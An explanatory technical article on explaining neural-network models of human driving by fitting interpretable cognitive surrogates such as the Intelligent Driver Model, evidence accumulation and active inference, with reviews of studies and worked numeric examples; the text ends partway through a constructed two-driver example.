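# Explaining Machine-Learned Driver Models with Interpretable Cognitive Surrogates

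## What learned driver models are and what a surrogate is meant to explain

A driver model predicts what a human driver would do in a given traffic situation, such as how hard to brake, whether to let another car in, or when to change lane. Researchers increasingly build these models by training neural networks on traffic recordings, but the numbers inside such a network have no evident meaning. Psychologists and traffic engineers also write cognitive models, whose parts represent perception, belief, preference or decision-making. One way to explain a network is to fit a cognitive model to its outputs and use the parts of the fitted model to explain the network's behavior.

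Suppose an engineer replays a motorway merge in simulation. A car moves from the on-ramp into the lane, and the network driving the car behind it brakes about a second later than she thinks a person would. She has a full record of the braking, to a tenth of a second, but it doesn't explain the delay. The network may not have detected the merging car until it was already in the lane, it may have predicted that the car would yield, or it may accept gaps that most drivers would find too small. Each of these would produce the same late braking but need a different repair, so she cannot tell from a single replay which repair to make.

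She can learn more from probe scenarios, which are traffic situations constructed to test how the network responds. If the network had not detected the car, shifting the car a few metres along the ramp should not change the braking. If it had predicted that the car would yield, giving the car such a clear lead that yielding would make no sense should make the network brake earlier. If it accepts small gaps, it should also follow closely behind cars that have been in its lane all along.

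"Expected" and "accepts" describe people, and it is not obvious what they refer to in a network. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), which reviews 200 driver models, uses a few functions to describe a driver. An observation function gives what the driver perceives. An internal state, updated with every observation, holds goals, traits and a mental picture of the surroundings. A policy turns the internal state into an action. In these terms, failing to register the car is a fault of observation, expecting it to yield is part of the internal state, and tolerating small gaps is a trait, which can equally count as a parameter of the policy. A learned driver model usually has no labelled place for any of this. Brown and colleagues call such a model a black box, with many parameters set by minimising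 an error over training data.

Late braking may also have a cause that isn't psychological. Much of the training data consists of logs each recorded by a single car's sensors. If a vehicle ahead brakes for an obstacle that those sensors cannot see, the log records the braking but not the obstacle. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* that networks trained on such logs learn to reproduce the action without its cause, which leads to abnormal stops and unsafe interactions in simulation. Late braking could arise in the same way. If a driver held her speed because the merging driver waved her on, the log would include her speed but not the wave. In that case, all of the engineer's psychological explanations would be wrong, even if one of them fit well.

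### What the models are for, and what they compute

An automated vehicle uses a driver model to forecast what the surrounding cars will do over the next few seconds. In simulation, a driver model controls the surrounding cars so that developers can look for weaknesses in the vehicle's planning software before they show up in real traffic. Brown and colleagues explain that prediction runs online, on the vehicle's actual situation, while simulation runs offline and explores situations that might arise. Cornelisse (2025), in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, a report from a workshop on evaluating autonomous vehicles, describes a further use, as a standard of human performance. After a crash, an analyst can use a driver model to assess whether a person could reasonably have avoided the collision, and regulators use benchmarks to assess much the same thing.

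SMART-R1 is a fair example of what current models take in and put out. Pei, Shi and Shen built it for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition in simulating traffic, and describe it in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). The model receives ten past steps of every road user's track, a tenth of a second apart, along with the current state of the scene and a detailed map. It must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, each giving the position and heading of up to 128 road users at 80 time steps. It builds these from a fixed vocabulary of short template motions. At each step, it assigns every template a probability for each road user, samples one according to those probabilities, moves the road users accordingly, and repeats the process from the new scene.

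The network's output closest to a decision is a probability distribution over small movements. When the engineer asks why the network braked late, she is asking why the probability moved from "carry on" to "slow down" when it did rather than a second earlier. The output doesn't show why, and she can't read the network itself, which has about seven million parameters.

The way the network was trained does not fully explain its behaviour either. Pei and colleagues start with behaviour cloning, in which the network is trained to output the action that the human took in a recorded situation. They then fine-tune it on its own simulated drives, in one stage using the competition's realism score as the reward. The fine-tuned network may therefore do some things because they raised the score rather than because people in the data did them.

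How engineers run a model can also affect its behavior. In an open-loop test, the model predicts the next action from recorded history. In a closed-loop test, it drives in simulation, where its earlier actions affect the situations it encounters later. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that a trajectory predictor queried at every step of a simulation in effect becomes a driver, but its training did not prepare it for its own mistakes. The network's late braking might therefore appear only in closed loop, after the network has drifted into a position that no recorded driver was in.

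### What a surrogate is

A surrogate is an interpretable model fitted to the outputs of a learned driver model in order to explain it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review, gives the standard definition in the driving literature. It defines a surrogate as a model that is interpretable by design and "approximates the behaviour of a black box algorithm", and so explains that algorithm in terms people can follow. In the review, "interpretable by design" means that the model's construction reveals the explicit causal relationship between its inputs and outputs. Fitting a surrogate usually requires only the ability to give the network situations and record its outputs, without access to its internals.

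By this definition, a surrogate must both approximate the original model and be interpretable, and a model can meet either requirement without the other. A second neural network could approximate the first almost perfectly but explain nothing, while a one-line rule such as "it brakes when the gap is short" is easy to understand but may approximate the network badly. Describing a model in psychological terms doesn't settle whether it is interpretable. Cornelisse found that researchers at the workshop used the word "interpretable" in quite different ways, and asked whether a mechanistic model with 20 interacting parameters still qualifies, given how few variables a person can hold in mind.

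A surrogate doesn't have to be cognitive. A decision tree fitted to the merging network might give the rule "if the gap is under 12 metres and closing faster than 3 metres per second, brake". This rule is readable and may be enough for debugging, but it doesn't answer the engineer's question, because a threshold of 12 metres could reflect late detection or a preference for short gaps. A cognitive surrogate has separate parts for detection and preference, and the choice of cognitive model determines which parts are available.

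A global surrogate is meant to hold over all situations of interest, such as all motorway driving, and a local surrogate only near a single situation. To build a local one, the engineer slightly varies the positions and speeds in her one merge and fits a simple model to the responses. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate scope, the cohort, for a group of situations. They describe surrogates in general as global, although their table marks three of the six surrogate methods it lists for planning and prediction as purely local. The scope the engineer needs depends on what she wants to claim. "In this merge the braking depended on the gap and hardly at all on the closing speed" is a local finding. "This network accepts small gaps" is a claim about how the network behaves in general, which local fitting around one merge cannot establish.

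### Human drivers, the network and the surrogate

Three objects are now in play, and so there are three comparisons to make. Write h(s) for what human drivers do in situation s, f(s) for what the learned driver model does, and g(s) for what the surrogate does. Fidelity is how closely g reproduces f. Human-likeness is how closely any driver model reproduces real human drivers, so f has a degree of human-likeness and g has its own. (Papers on traffic simulation, including Pei and colleagues, also use "fidelity" for closeness to recorded driving, which invites exactly the wrong conclusion.)

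Suppose that in some merge people brake at 3 m/s² and the network brakes at 2 m/s². A surrogate that also brakes at 2 m/s² has perfect fidelity to the network and reproduces its error. If the surrogate braked at 3 m/s² instead, it would match people perfectly but could not explain this network, because it would leave out the error the engineer wanted explained.

The three distances constrain each other a little. If each is a root-mean-square difference over the same situations, the surrogate's distance from people must lie between the difference and the sum of the other two distances. For example, if the network is 0.5 m/s² from people and the surrogate is 0.5 m/s² from the network, the surrogate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.0 m/s² from people. The third distance is guaranteed to be very small only when the other two are, and even then only on average, so the differences in individual situations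 can still be large.

Researchers do not need a surrogate to test whether a network matches human drivers. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested three machine-learned models on motorway merging. They gave each model three seconds of recorded history and analysed its predictions for the next five seconds as a behavioural scientist would analyse people. All three models closely matched the human pattern of who passes the merging point first, with R² above 0.99 on both highways studied. They did not match human courtesy on the US101 highway, where human drivers changed lane more often when a merging car was due at the merging point within a second of them. None of the models showed a significant difference in that situation. The model with the smallest position error (4.5 metres at five seconds, against 5.6 and 6.2 for the others) predicted the fewest lane changes during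 merges.

The courtesy result is not strong evidence. The human effect was significant on one highway, at a look-back of five seconds (p = 0.037), and a model that predicts few lane changes is unlikely to show a significant difference in them. If the result holds, the courtesy parameter in a cognitive model would be positive when the model is fitted to the US101 drivers, but should be near zero when it is fitted to one of the networks. Using the human value to explain the network would therefore attribute the network's behavior partly to courtesy, which has no effect on it.

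Realism scores in the Waymo competition also measure human-likeness. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.3985 for a baseline in which every road user continues at constant velocity. Cornelisse says it is hard to tell what a gap of 0.02 means near the top. A high score doesn't show why the network brakes or whether a given surrogate is faithful to it.

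"The surrogate matches people" is also a separate claim, since one can compare an interpretable model with human recordings even when no network exists. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) does this for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, which scored 0.653 for realism in the 2024 edition of the same competition. That score is respectable for rules with few parameters, but it gives no information about any network.

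### Three practices that are easy to confuse

All the studies below use traffic data to fit a cognitive or otherwise interpretable model, and the papers can look much alike. Asking what each model was fitted to reproduce helps tell them apart.

Researchers produce a surrogate only when they fit a cognitive model to a network's outputs. They adjust g until g(s) is close to f(s), and leave the network unchanged. The fitted parameters describe the network, so a preferred gap of 8 metres would mean that the network behaves as a driver with that preference would.

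When researchers fit the model directly to human data, they adjust g until g(s) is close to h(s), and the parameters describe people. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026) do this in *NOVA*. Their motivation, that deep networks can predict that a driver will brake but can't explain why, would also suit a paper on surrogates, but they search for compact formulas in 4.8 million observations of human driving. They also calibrated the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that gives acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed, to the same kind of data, and it did worse than always predicting the average acceleration (R² of −68%). The IDM therefore describes those drivers' moment-to-moment acceleration poorly, but it might still work as a surrogate, because a network may respond more smoothly than the people it learned from, and the formula could then fit the network better than it fits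 them.

Some cases are borderline. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues combined neural networks with symbolic regression, an automated search for explicit formulas, to obtain car-following relationships. A formula found this way is a surrogate, though not a cognitive one, if the search runs on a network's outputs, but it describes drivers if the search runs on the recordings.

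The remaining practice is to build cognitive structure into the network and train the combination on the data, so that the explanation is part of the model and there is no separate g. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, 2023) does this with active inference, the theory that people act to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty, given their beliefs about the world. *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2022) embeds the IDM inside a deep network. *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models* (Mo, Shi and Di, 2020) is the most easily mistaken for a surrogate method, because one variant trains a network to predict acceleration and estimates the parameters of a formula such as the IDM in the same run. The resulting parameters are readable, but the formula helped shape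 the network and was not fitted afterward to explain it.

Methods that alter an existing network also belong in this last group. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) starts with a finished motion planner, replaces its final layer with a classifier for human-readable concepts, and adds a new output layer on top. The resulting explanations are therefore about the altered planner, not the original.

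Fitting a cognitive model to a network's outputs is rare in the driving literature. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and kept 84 papers. Their table of surrogate methods for planning and prediction has six entries, none of which uses a cognitive model of driving as the surrogate. Two use SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input features, one uses a related measure called mean impact value, and two use decision trees. The sixth, Gyevnar and colleagues' CEMA, is labelled "cognitive model" but draws on a theory of how people select causes when they explain something. It simulates alternative versions of a scene to find out what influenced a vehicle's planner and then words the answer accordingly. No part of it represents a driver's perception or preferences. Most of the six methods explain an automated vehicle's own decisions rather than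 a model of human drivers.

The count is limited because the search is three years old and required words about explanation together with words about safety or trust, so it would have missed a traffic psychology paper that used neither. The more recent survey by Rahmani and colleagues includes a family of cognitive and physics-informed methods, but these also build theories of attention, risk perception and decision-making into learning-based architectures. Few published studies, then, do what the engineer with the late-braking network wants. Most of the guidance available to her comes from related work in which researchers fitted decision trees to networks or cognitive models to people.

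## Cognitive models of driving that can serve as surrogates

Before fitting a surrogate to her late-braking network, the engineer has to choose a cognitive model. Her choice limits the possible explanations, because a surrogate can represent only causes for which it has parameters. If the real cause is missing from the model, the fit will still produce an explanation, but in terms of the parameters the model does have.

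Researchers tuned all the models below to human drivers rather than neural networks, but their studies still show which behaviours each model can produce and which parts it needs to produce them.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM is the simplest candidate. With v for the driver's own speed, d for the gap to the car ahead and Δv for the closing speed, the formula is:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/d)²]

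D = d₀ + max(0, v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)))

Here Δv is the driver's own speed minus the leader's, so it is positive when the gap is shrinking. D is the gap the driver wants at that moment. Five parameters describe the driver: her desired speed v₀, the minimum gap d₀ she keeps at a standstill, the time headway T she keeps while moving, her maximum acceleration a, and her comfortable braking deceleration b. The exponent δ controls how her acceleration tapers off as she nears her desired speed, and modellers usually set it to 4.

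Suppose a driver has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a headway of 1.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². She is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another car. If both cars have the same speed, her desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴ ≈ 0.20 and the gap term is (32/40)² = 0.64, which leaves an acceleration of about +0.16 m/s². She speeds up gently because she has more room than she wants. If she is instead closing on the other car at 5 m/s, the closing-speed term adds about 41 m to her desired gap. The gap term rises to about 3.3, and she brakes at about 2.5 m/s².

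The sign convention for the speed difference is easy to get wrong. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, print the formula with the same plus sign but define the speed difference in their notation table as the leader's speed minus the follower's. In a simulation that uses this formula and definition, the driver in the closing case above accelerates toward the car ahead at 0.8 m/s².

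The IDM is more a behavioural rule than a cognitive theory. It gives the braking for a given gap and closing speed, but it doesn't represent how a driver perceives them, what she expects the other car to do, or when she decides. It also has no steering, so it can't represent a choice between braking and changing lanes.

Because the IDM has no perception parameter, it can fit a perception delay only by changing other parameters. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the driver in the closing case, except that it responds to information one second old. It reacts to a gap of 45 m when the true gap is 40 m, and brakes at 1.8 m/s² instead of 2.5. An IDM without a delay gives the same braking at 40 m if its headway is 1.1 s instead of 1.5 s. In this situation, the fit would misrepresent late detection as a shorter desired headway. More probe scenarios might reveal the mismatch, but the IDM has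 no parameter that could identify late detection as the cause.

Punzo and colleagues tried to supply the missing parts by combining five versions of the IDM with every compatible mix of four kinds of addition: perception delays, perception errors, anticipation, and adaptive behaviour such as keeping a longer headway when driving becomes demanding. Anticipation could mean extrapolating from delayed information or watching up to three cars ahead. The researchers calibrated each of the resulting 800 variants separately to each of 109 recorded car-following trajectories from the United States, Germany and Japan.

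They argue that comparing average errors hides real differences because different models do well on different drivers, so they counted how often each model was best or worst on a single trajectory. Among the five base versions, the original IDM was best on 10 trajectories and worst on 44. Their own variant, the M-IDM, was best on 57 and worst on 3. The M-IDM keeps the original formula while the driver has at least her desired gap and switches to a different rule when she has less.

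The additions improved the fit further. In the M-IDM family, perception errors that vary with attention cut the error measure by 34% but added ten parameters. A varying delay combined with extrapolation cut it by 32%, also with ten extra parameters. Adaptive headways cut it by 27% with six, and watching several cars ahead cut it by 20% with only two. All four together cut it by 81%, well below the sum of the separate reductions. The recordings were too short to hold part of each one back for testing, so these are calibration errors, and some of the improvement may be overfitting.

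The same models did badly on safety. When Punzo and colleagues simulated ordinary traffic with the calibrated parameters, most of the variants that could crash produced at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million kilometres, about 10,000 times the rate on an Italian motorway network. Having the simulated driver watch several cars ahead raised the collision rate roughly tenfold, although it should help a driver avoid collisions. The researchers suggest that when the first car in a line pulls away, the averaged spacing grows and the simulated driver behaves as if it had more room than it does. An addition to a model can therefore improve the fit without doing what its designers intended. Before interpreting a parameter in a fitted surrogate as anticipation, an engineer should check that it makes the simulated driver anticipate.

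### Evidence accumulation

A fixed delay is a poor description of how people respond to danger, because they respond sooner when a conflict develops faster. Evidence accumulation explains this by assuming that a driver sums evidence over time and responds once the total reaches a threshold:

E(t) = E(t − Δt) + λ·ε(t) + noise, with a response when E(t) ≥ B

The input ε(t) is the evidence arriving at time t. The rate λ represents how efficiently the driver processes it, and the threshold B represents how cautious she is about responding. Random noise makes her response time vary between identical situations. The output is the time at which she responds.

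A driver following another car can tell that she is closing on it partly from looming, the growth of the lead car's image. A car of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of about w/d radians, and at closing speed Δv that angle grows at about w·Δv/d² radians per second. Looming therefore weakens rapidly with distance. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, use a detection threshold of 0.00215 radians per second from earlier research. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a car 1.72 m wide crosses that threshold at about 63 m, so a driver farther back would not notice that she was closing.

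With a fixed accumulation threshold, the modelled driver responds sooner when the gap closes faster. If the evidence is looming, λ is 1 and there is no noise, the accumulated total is how much the image of the car ahead has grown. Suppose a driver starts 40 m behind the car and responds once the image has grown by 0.01 radians, a value chosen for illustration. The gap has then shrunk to about 32 m, which takes 1.5 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s and half as long at 10 m/s.

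This gives the engineer two separate parameters that can explain a late response. A high looming threshold means the evidence arrives late, and a high B means the driver waits for more of it. (Without noise, only the ratio of B to λ affects the timing, so Schumann and colleagues fix B at 1 and adjust λ alone.) She should interpret a fitted looming threshold cautiously, because a network such as SMART-R1 receives coordinates instead of images. The threshold would describe when the network responds, not what it can detect.

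An accumulator alone cannot represent what the driver does after reaching the threshold, so modellers usually attach a fixed response such as braking. Looming strictly applies only to objects straight ahead, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge. A car coming down an on-ramp approaches from the side, so a model of the engineer's merge would need evidence other than looming.

### Active inference

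Active inference covers perception, expectation and choice in one model. It takes the driver's observations as input and outputs the next action, which can include steering as well as acceleration. At every step, the simulated driver updates a belief about the world and then chooses a plan.

The belief Q(s) is a probability distribution over states of the world that the driver can't observe directly, such as whether a merging car is going to yield. After an observation o, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

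Q(sₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | sₜ) · Σ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · Q(sₜ₋₁)

The sum over possible previous states predicts the current state from her old belief and her last action aₜ₋₁. The first factor then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the merging car will yield, and then sees that it hasn't slowed. If a yielding car would not have slowed by then 30% of the time, and a non-yielding car 90% of the time, her belief that it will yield falls to 57%. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different update that averages logarithms, which follows from the theory's more general principle of minimising a quantity called free energy.

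To choose a plan π, a sequence of future actions, the driver compares the expected free energy of the alternatives and takes the lowest:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Both averages are taken over what the driver expects to observe if she follows the plan. The first term is goal-seeking. P(o) is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations she prefers, such as travelling at her usual speed in her own lane, so plans that lead to those observations score well. The second term is information-seeking. KL measures the difference between two distributions, here the driver's belief before and after an observation, so a plan scores well if she expects it to change her belief.

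Engström and colleagues apply this to driving past an object that could be hiding a pedestrian. Suppose the driver thinks the chance of a pedestrian is 50%. Moving to where she has a clear view is worth 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in the second term, because she would then know whether a pedestrian is there. In fog, where the same view gives the right answer only 70% of the time, the move is worth 0.08. Both terms use the same units, so the model can trade progress against information without a separate rule for caution.

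The preferences determine how a driver trades one goal against another. In the collision-avoidance model of Schumann and colleagues, the penalty for driving below the preferred speed is twice the square of the shortfall, per time step. The penalty for a standstill is therefore 200 for a driver who prefers 10 m/s and 1,250 for one who prefers 25 m/s, while the penalty for driving on a lane boundary or in an opposing lane is 1,000. This comparison leaves out other penalties, such as the one for the effort of hard braking, but it helps explain why their simulated driver usually brakes at low speeds and swerves at high ones.

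In the model, the observations, the belief and the preferences each correspond to one of the engineer's three explanations. Fitting the model may still not distinguish these explanations, because different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same driving.

### A collision-avoidance model and its parts

Schumann and colleagues combine active inference with evidence accumulation. Their simulated driver perceives the car ahead through looming and predicts many possible paths for it, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the car starts to break them. The driver then compares the expected outcome of its current plan with the best possible outcome. The gap between them, called "surprise", accumulates, and the driver makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold. The driver can consider only a limited number of plans and needs 0.2 s to move its foot between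 pedals.

In one simulation, the driver slowed 1.4 s after the car ahead started braking. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 s to move its foot. The engineer wants this sort of breakdown for her network's extra second.

The researchers tested the model in three situations. In the first, a lead car brakes hard. In the second, an oncoming car enters the driver's lane at a steep or medium angle, or makes a shallow incursion into only part of the lane. In the third, a car turns right into the driver's lane without yielding, either after waiting at the stop line or without stopping. They tuned thirteen parameters by hand on the first two situations and left them unchanged for the third.

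The model reproduced the main patterns in the human data. Like people, it braked later when the initial gap was longer. In the medium incursion, where the oncoming car left no clear way out, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%, so limited planning accounts for some of the crashes but not all. In the third situation, for which the model was not tuned, its median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the human ones. The model was less successful with steering, because people steered earlier in the shallow incursion than in the steep one and the simulated driver did not. In the shallow incursion, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

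Schumann and colleagues then removed seven components one at a time.

| Component removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Responses came much too early in all three situations. The simulated driver often braked to a halt and collided in the shallow incursion, but avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping. |
| Uncertainty in predicting the other car | No crashes in the incursions or at the intersection, unlike people. The simulated driver mostly steered toward the opposite lane, whatever the angle. |
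| Pedal constraint | Braking began about 0.2 s earlier. |
| Looming perception | Braking came too early behind a distant lead car, with little change elsewhere. |
| Looming threshold only | Nearly the same result as removing looming perception altogether. |
| Expectation that others follow the rules | Earlier reactions and almost no crashes at the intersection, fewer crashes in the medium incursion and more in the shallow one. Ordinary driving became unrealistically cautious. |
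| Value of information | No significant change, apart from response times behind a braking car. |

Several of these changes made the simulated driver safer and less human. Without uncertainty about the oncoming car, it avoided every crash by swerving early, based on a confident prediction that happened to be right. If the oncoming car had turned back into its lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. An engineer could compare the same versions of the model with a network's outputs. If the version without rule-following expectations matched the network better than the full model did, that would be some evidence that the network doesn't rely on other drivers to yield.

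The last row shows a limit of this approach. In these situations the driver can do little to learn more about the other car, so the information-seeking term barely affects behaviour. Such probe scenarios therefore could not show whether a network seeks information, even though the surrogate has a term for it. Testing for this would require scenes with hidden areas or distractions.

The evidence for the model is encouraging but incomplete. The researchers chose most of the tuned values after trying only three or four options each, and they used a single set of parameters for every simulated driver, so response times varied less than they do among people. They also tested ADAPT, a learned driver model, in the incursion scenario and found that it did not capture human behaviour well, but they did not fit their own model to ADAPT's outputs. Hand tuning would be impractical for that, and they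 suggest a possible alternative in work by Wei, whose Active Inference Driving Agent learns its parameters from data.

Even this model omits some causes of driving behavior. It had no representation of emotion until Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, added measures of valence and arousal. Valence is positive when things are going better than the driver expected, and arousal rises with uncertainty about whether a collision is coming. The researchers calculate both from the model's existing beliefs and plans, so the measures describe the simulated driver's state but do not yet change how it drives. The model still has no parameter that could make an angry driver brake late out of spite.

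The 2025 model also assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver. It therefore cannot represent another possible reason for late braking, which is that the driver expects the merging car to wait if she holds her speed.

### Models of interaction

The simplest interaction models predict a single choice, such as whether to yield or pass. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, base theirs on cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people depart from rational choice under risk. From the recent paths of two cars, the model estimates how good each outcome would be for the driver and how likely the other car is to yield. It then distorts the probabilities, because people tend to give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones:

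w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, there is no distortion. If γ is 0.6, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 90% chance as about 70%. A second parameter, α, controls how quickly additional benefit loses value. The output is the probability of passing.

Unlike the earlier models, this model separates what a driver believes from how much weight she gives that belief. But it does not model timing, so it could explain why a network yields but not why it yields a second late. Sun and colleagues fitted it to human drivers at a roundabout and report that it predicted their behavior about as well as a neural network did, with much less training data.

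Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, asked which psychological assumptions a model needs in order to reproduce known behaviours between drivers and pedestrians. Their group, at the University of Leeds, chose five:

- Priority assertion: a driver speeds up to deny a pedestrian the chance to cross.
- Short-stopping: a driver brakes harder than necessary and stops early, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
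- Yield acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Gap acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Early yield acceptance: a pedestrian starts to cross before the yielding car has fully stopped.

The model takes the movements of both road users and outputs adjustments to the driver's acceleration or the pedestrian's walking speed. Its parameters include the value of making progress and the penalties for collision risk, discomfort and breaking priority rules. For each version, the researchers searched the plausible parameter values for any that produced each behaviour. A failure therefore meant that the version could not produce the behaviour anywhere in the range they searched, not just that it was badly tuned.

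A basic version, which looked only half a second ahead, produced yield acceptance hesitation and early yield acceptance. Some versions with a theory of mind, in which each road user estimates what the other intends, also produced gap acceptance hesitation, but none of them produced short-stopping or priority assertion. The simulated driver did not look far enough ahead to predict that braking harder now would make the pedestrian more willing to cross.

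Those two behaviours appeared when the researchers combined long-term planning with a theory of mind in which each road user considers how the other will respond to her actions. Priority assertion was still modest, and gap acceptance hesitation was missing from every version that produced the other four behaviours. Adding noise to the pedestrian's perception restored it. Misjudging when the car will arrive could either delay her slightly or kill her, so slowing down is safer. Adding the same kind of noise to her evaluation of the options did not restore the hesitation, because it made her speed up as often as slow down.

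Markkula and colleagues narrowed down the remaining versions with data from a virtual-reality experiment, in which 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing between approaching cars. They report that the final model, which includes evidence accumulation, predicted the outcomes of a second experiment that they had not used to develop it. The model covers only movement along each road user's path, so it cannot represent a pedestrian who steps around the back of the car.

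The study suggests that too simple a surrogate could mislead the engineer. If her network brakes early and hard to let others in, a model that looks only half a second ahead cannot reproduce that, and the extra braking would show up in its fitted parameters as something else, perhaps an aversion to collisions.

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, models a situation much closer to hers, in which two drivers' lanes merge. Each driver has a plan that balances comfort and speed, and reveals it through the car's position, speed and acceleration. The other driver uses these to form a belief about where the car will be over the next few seconds, and the belief becomes less certain if the car behaves inconsistently. Perceived risk is the probability that the driver's own plan will overlap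 with the other car's expected position.

Each driver has two risk thresholds. If perceived risk rises above the upper one, the driver changes plan. If it stays below the lower one for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving. Traffic customs shift both thresholds, so one driver can have more reason to act than the other at the same level of risk. The model outputs an acceleration for each car. In the model's terms, the engineer's late-braking network might have a high upper threshold, or it might predict the merging car's path with too much certainty.

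Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with nine pairs of people in a simplified driving simulator. The participants saw the road from above and could accelerate and brake but not steer. Neither driver had the right of way. Across 990 trials, people collided 28 times and the model 29 times, and the researchers excluded these trials from the rest of the comparison. People tended to hold a constant acceleration and then change it abruptly, which gave their speed traces a roughly triangular shape that the model reproduced. The researchers report that the model also matched who went first and how much room the drivers left. But they had fitted both thresholds for each driver to the same experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction for new drivers or a new road would be.

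The Leeds and Delft models make different assumptions about how drivers behave. In the best Leeds model, each road user acts on the assumption that the other will act in his or her own interest. For the Delft model, Siebinga and colleagues reject the assumption that drivers are rational, and a driver acts only to bring risk under control. Short-stopping could help the engineer choose between them. If her network keeps braking harder after the risk of a collision has become negligible, and does so only when this could persuade the other driver to go, the Leeds model has a mechanism for that behaviour. The Delft model has no parameter for braking as persuasion, because a driver's plan takes account of comfort, speed and risk but not of its effect on the other driver.

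## Fitting a surrogate to a learned driver model, step by step

Suppose the engineer has chosen a cognitive model with a detection threshold, a belief about whether the merging car will yield, and a preferred gap. She needs to find the parameter values that make it drive like her network. She can borrow most of the steps from psychologists, who fit cognitive models to people, and from machine-learning researchers, who fit simple models to networks and call this policy distillation.

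### The question and the range of situations

She starts by writing down her question and the driving conditions in which the answer should hold. For example, she might ask why the network brakes late when one car merges from an on-ramp at 15 to 30 m/s in free-flowing traffic. A surrogate fitted to these merges may fail in a traffic jam, and she couldn't tell from the fit whether it would.

She also has to decide what information the surrogate receives. SMART-R1 takes in one second of every road user's track, whereas the IDM uses only the current speed, gap and closing speed. If the network reacts to what the merging car was doing half a second ago, the fit will distort the headway or some other parameter, as in the earlier example of a one-second delay.

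Before fitting anything, she should write down what each explanation predicts. Otherwise, she can read almost any set of fitted values as support for one of them.

### Choosing probe scenarios

A network is much easier to test than a person. In traffic recordings, each situation occurs once, with a driver whose habits the analyst doesn't know. If two drivers brake at different times in similar merges, the cause could be the situation, the driver or chance. The engineer can put her network in exactly the same merge a thousand times, or read off the probability it assigns to each action. She can then move the merging car one metre and change nothing else. She can also set up near-crashes, which are rare in recordings and unsafe to stage with people outside a driving simulator.

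The network may have seen few near-crashes in training, though, so its response to one may have little in common with its ordinary driving. That response still matters if her simulations produce near-crashes. But a single set of parameters fitted to both kinds of driving might describe neither well, so she should fit each kind separately before she tries to fit them together.

Probe scenarios also need plausible motion histories, because the network takes a second of history as input. A car that appears halfway down the ramp needs a track showing how it got there. If the track implies an impossible acceleration, the network may respond to the acceleration instead of the gap.

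### A constructed example with two parameters

The following example uses invented drivers and the IDM as the surrogate. It shows that an engineer can learn less from a thousand badly chosen probes than from two good ones.

Driver A has a minimum gap of 2 m and a headway of 1.5 s. Driver B has a minimum gap of 8 m and a headway of 1.2 s. Their other parameters are the same: a desired speed of 30 m/s, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². When each follows a car travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is the minimum gap plus speed times headway:

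| Speed | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m | 8 + 20 × 1.2 = 32 m |
| 5 m/s | 2 + 5 × 1.5 = 9.5 m | 8 + 5 × 1.2 = 14 m |

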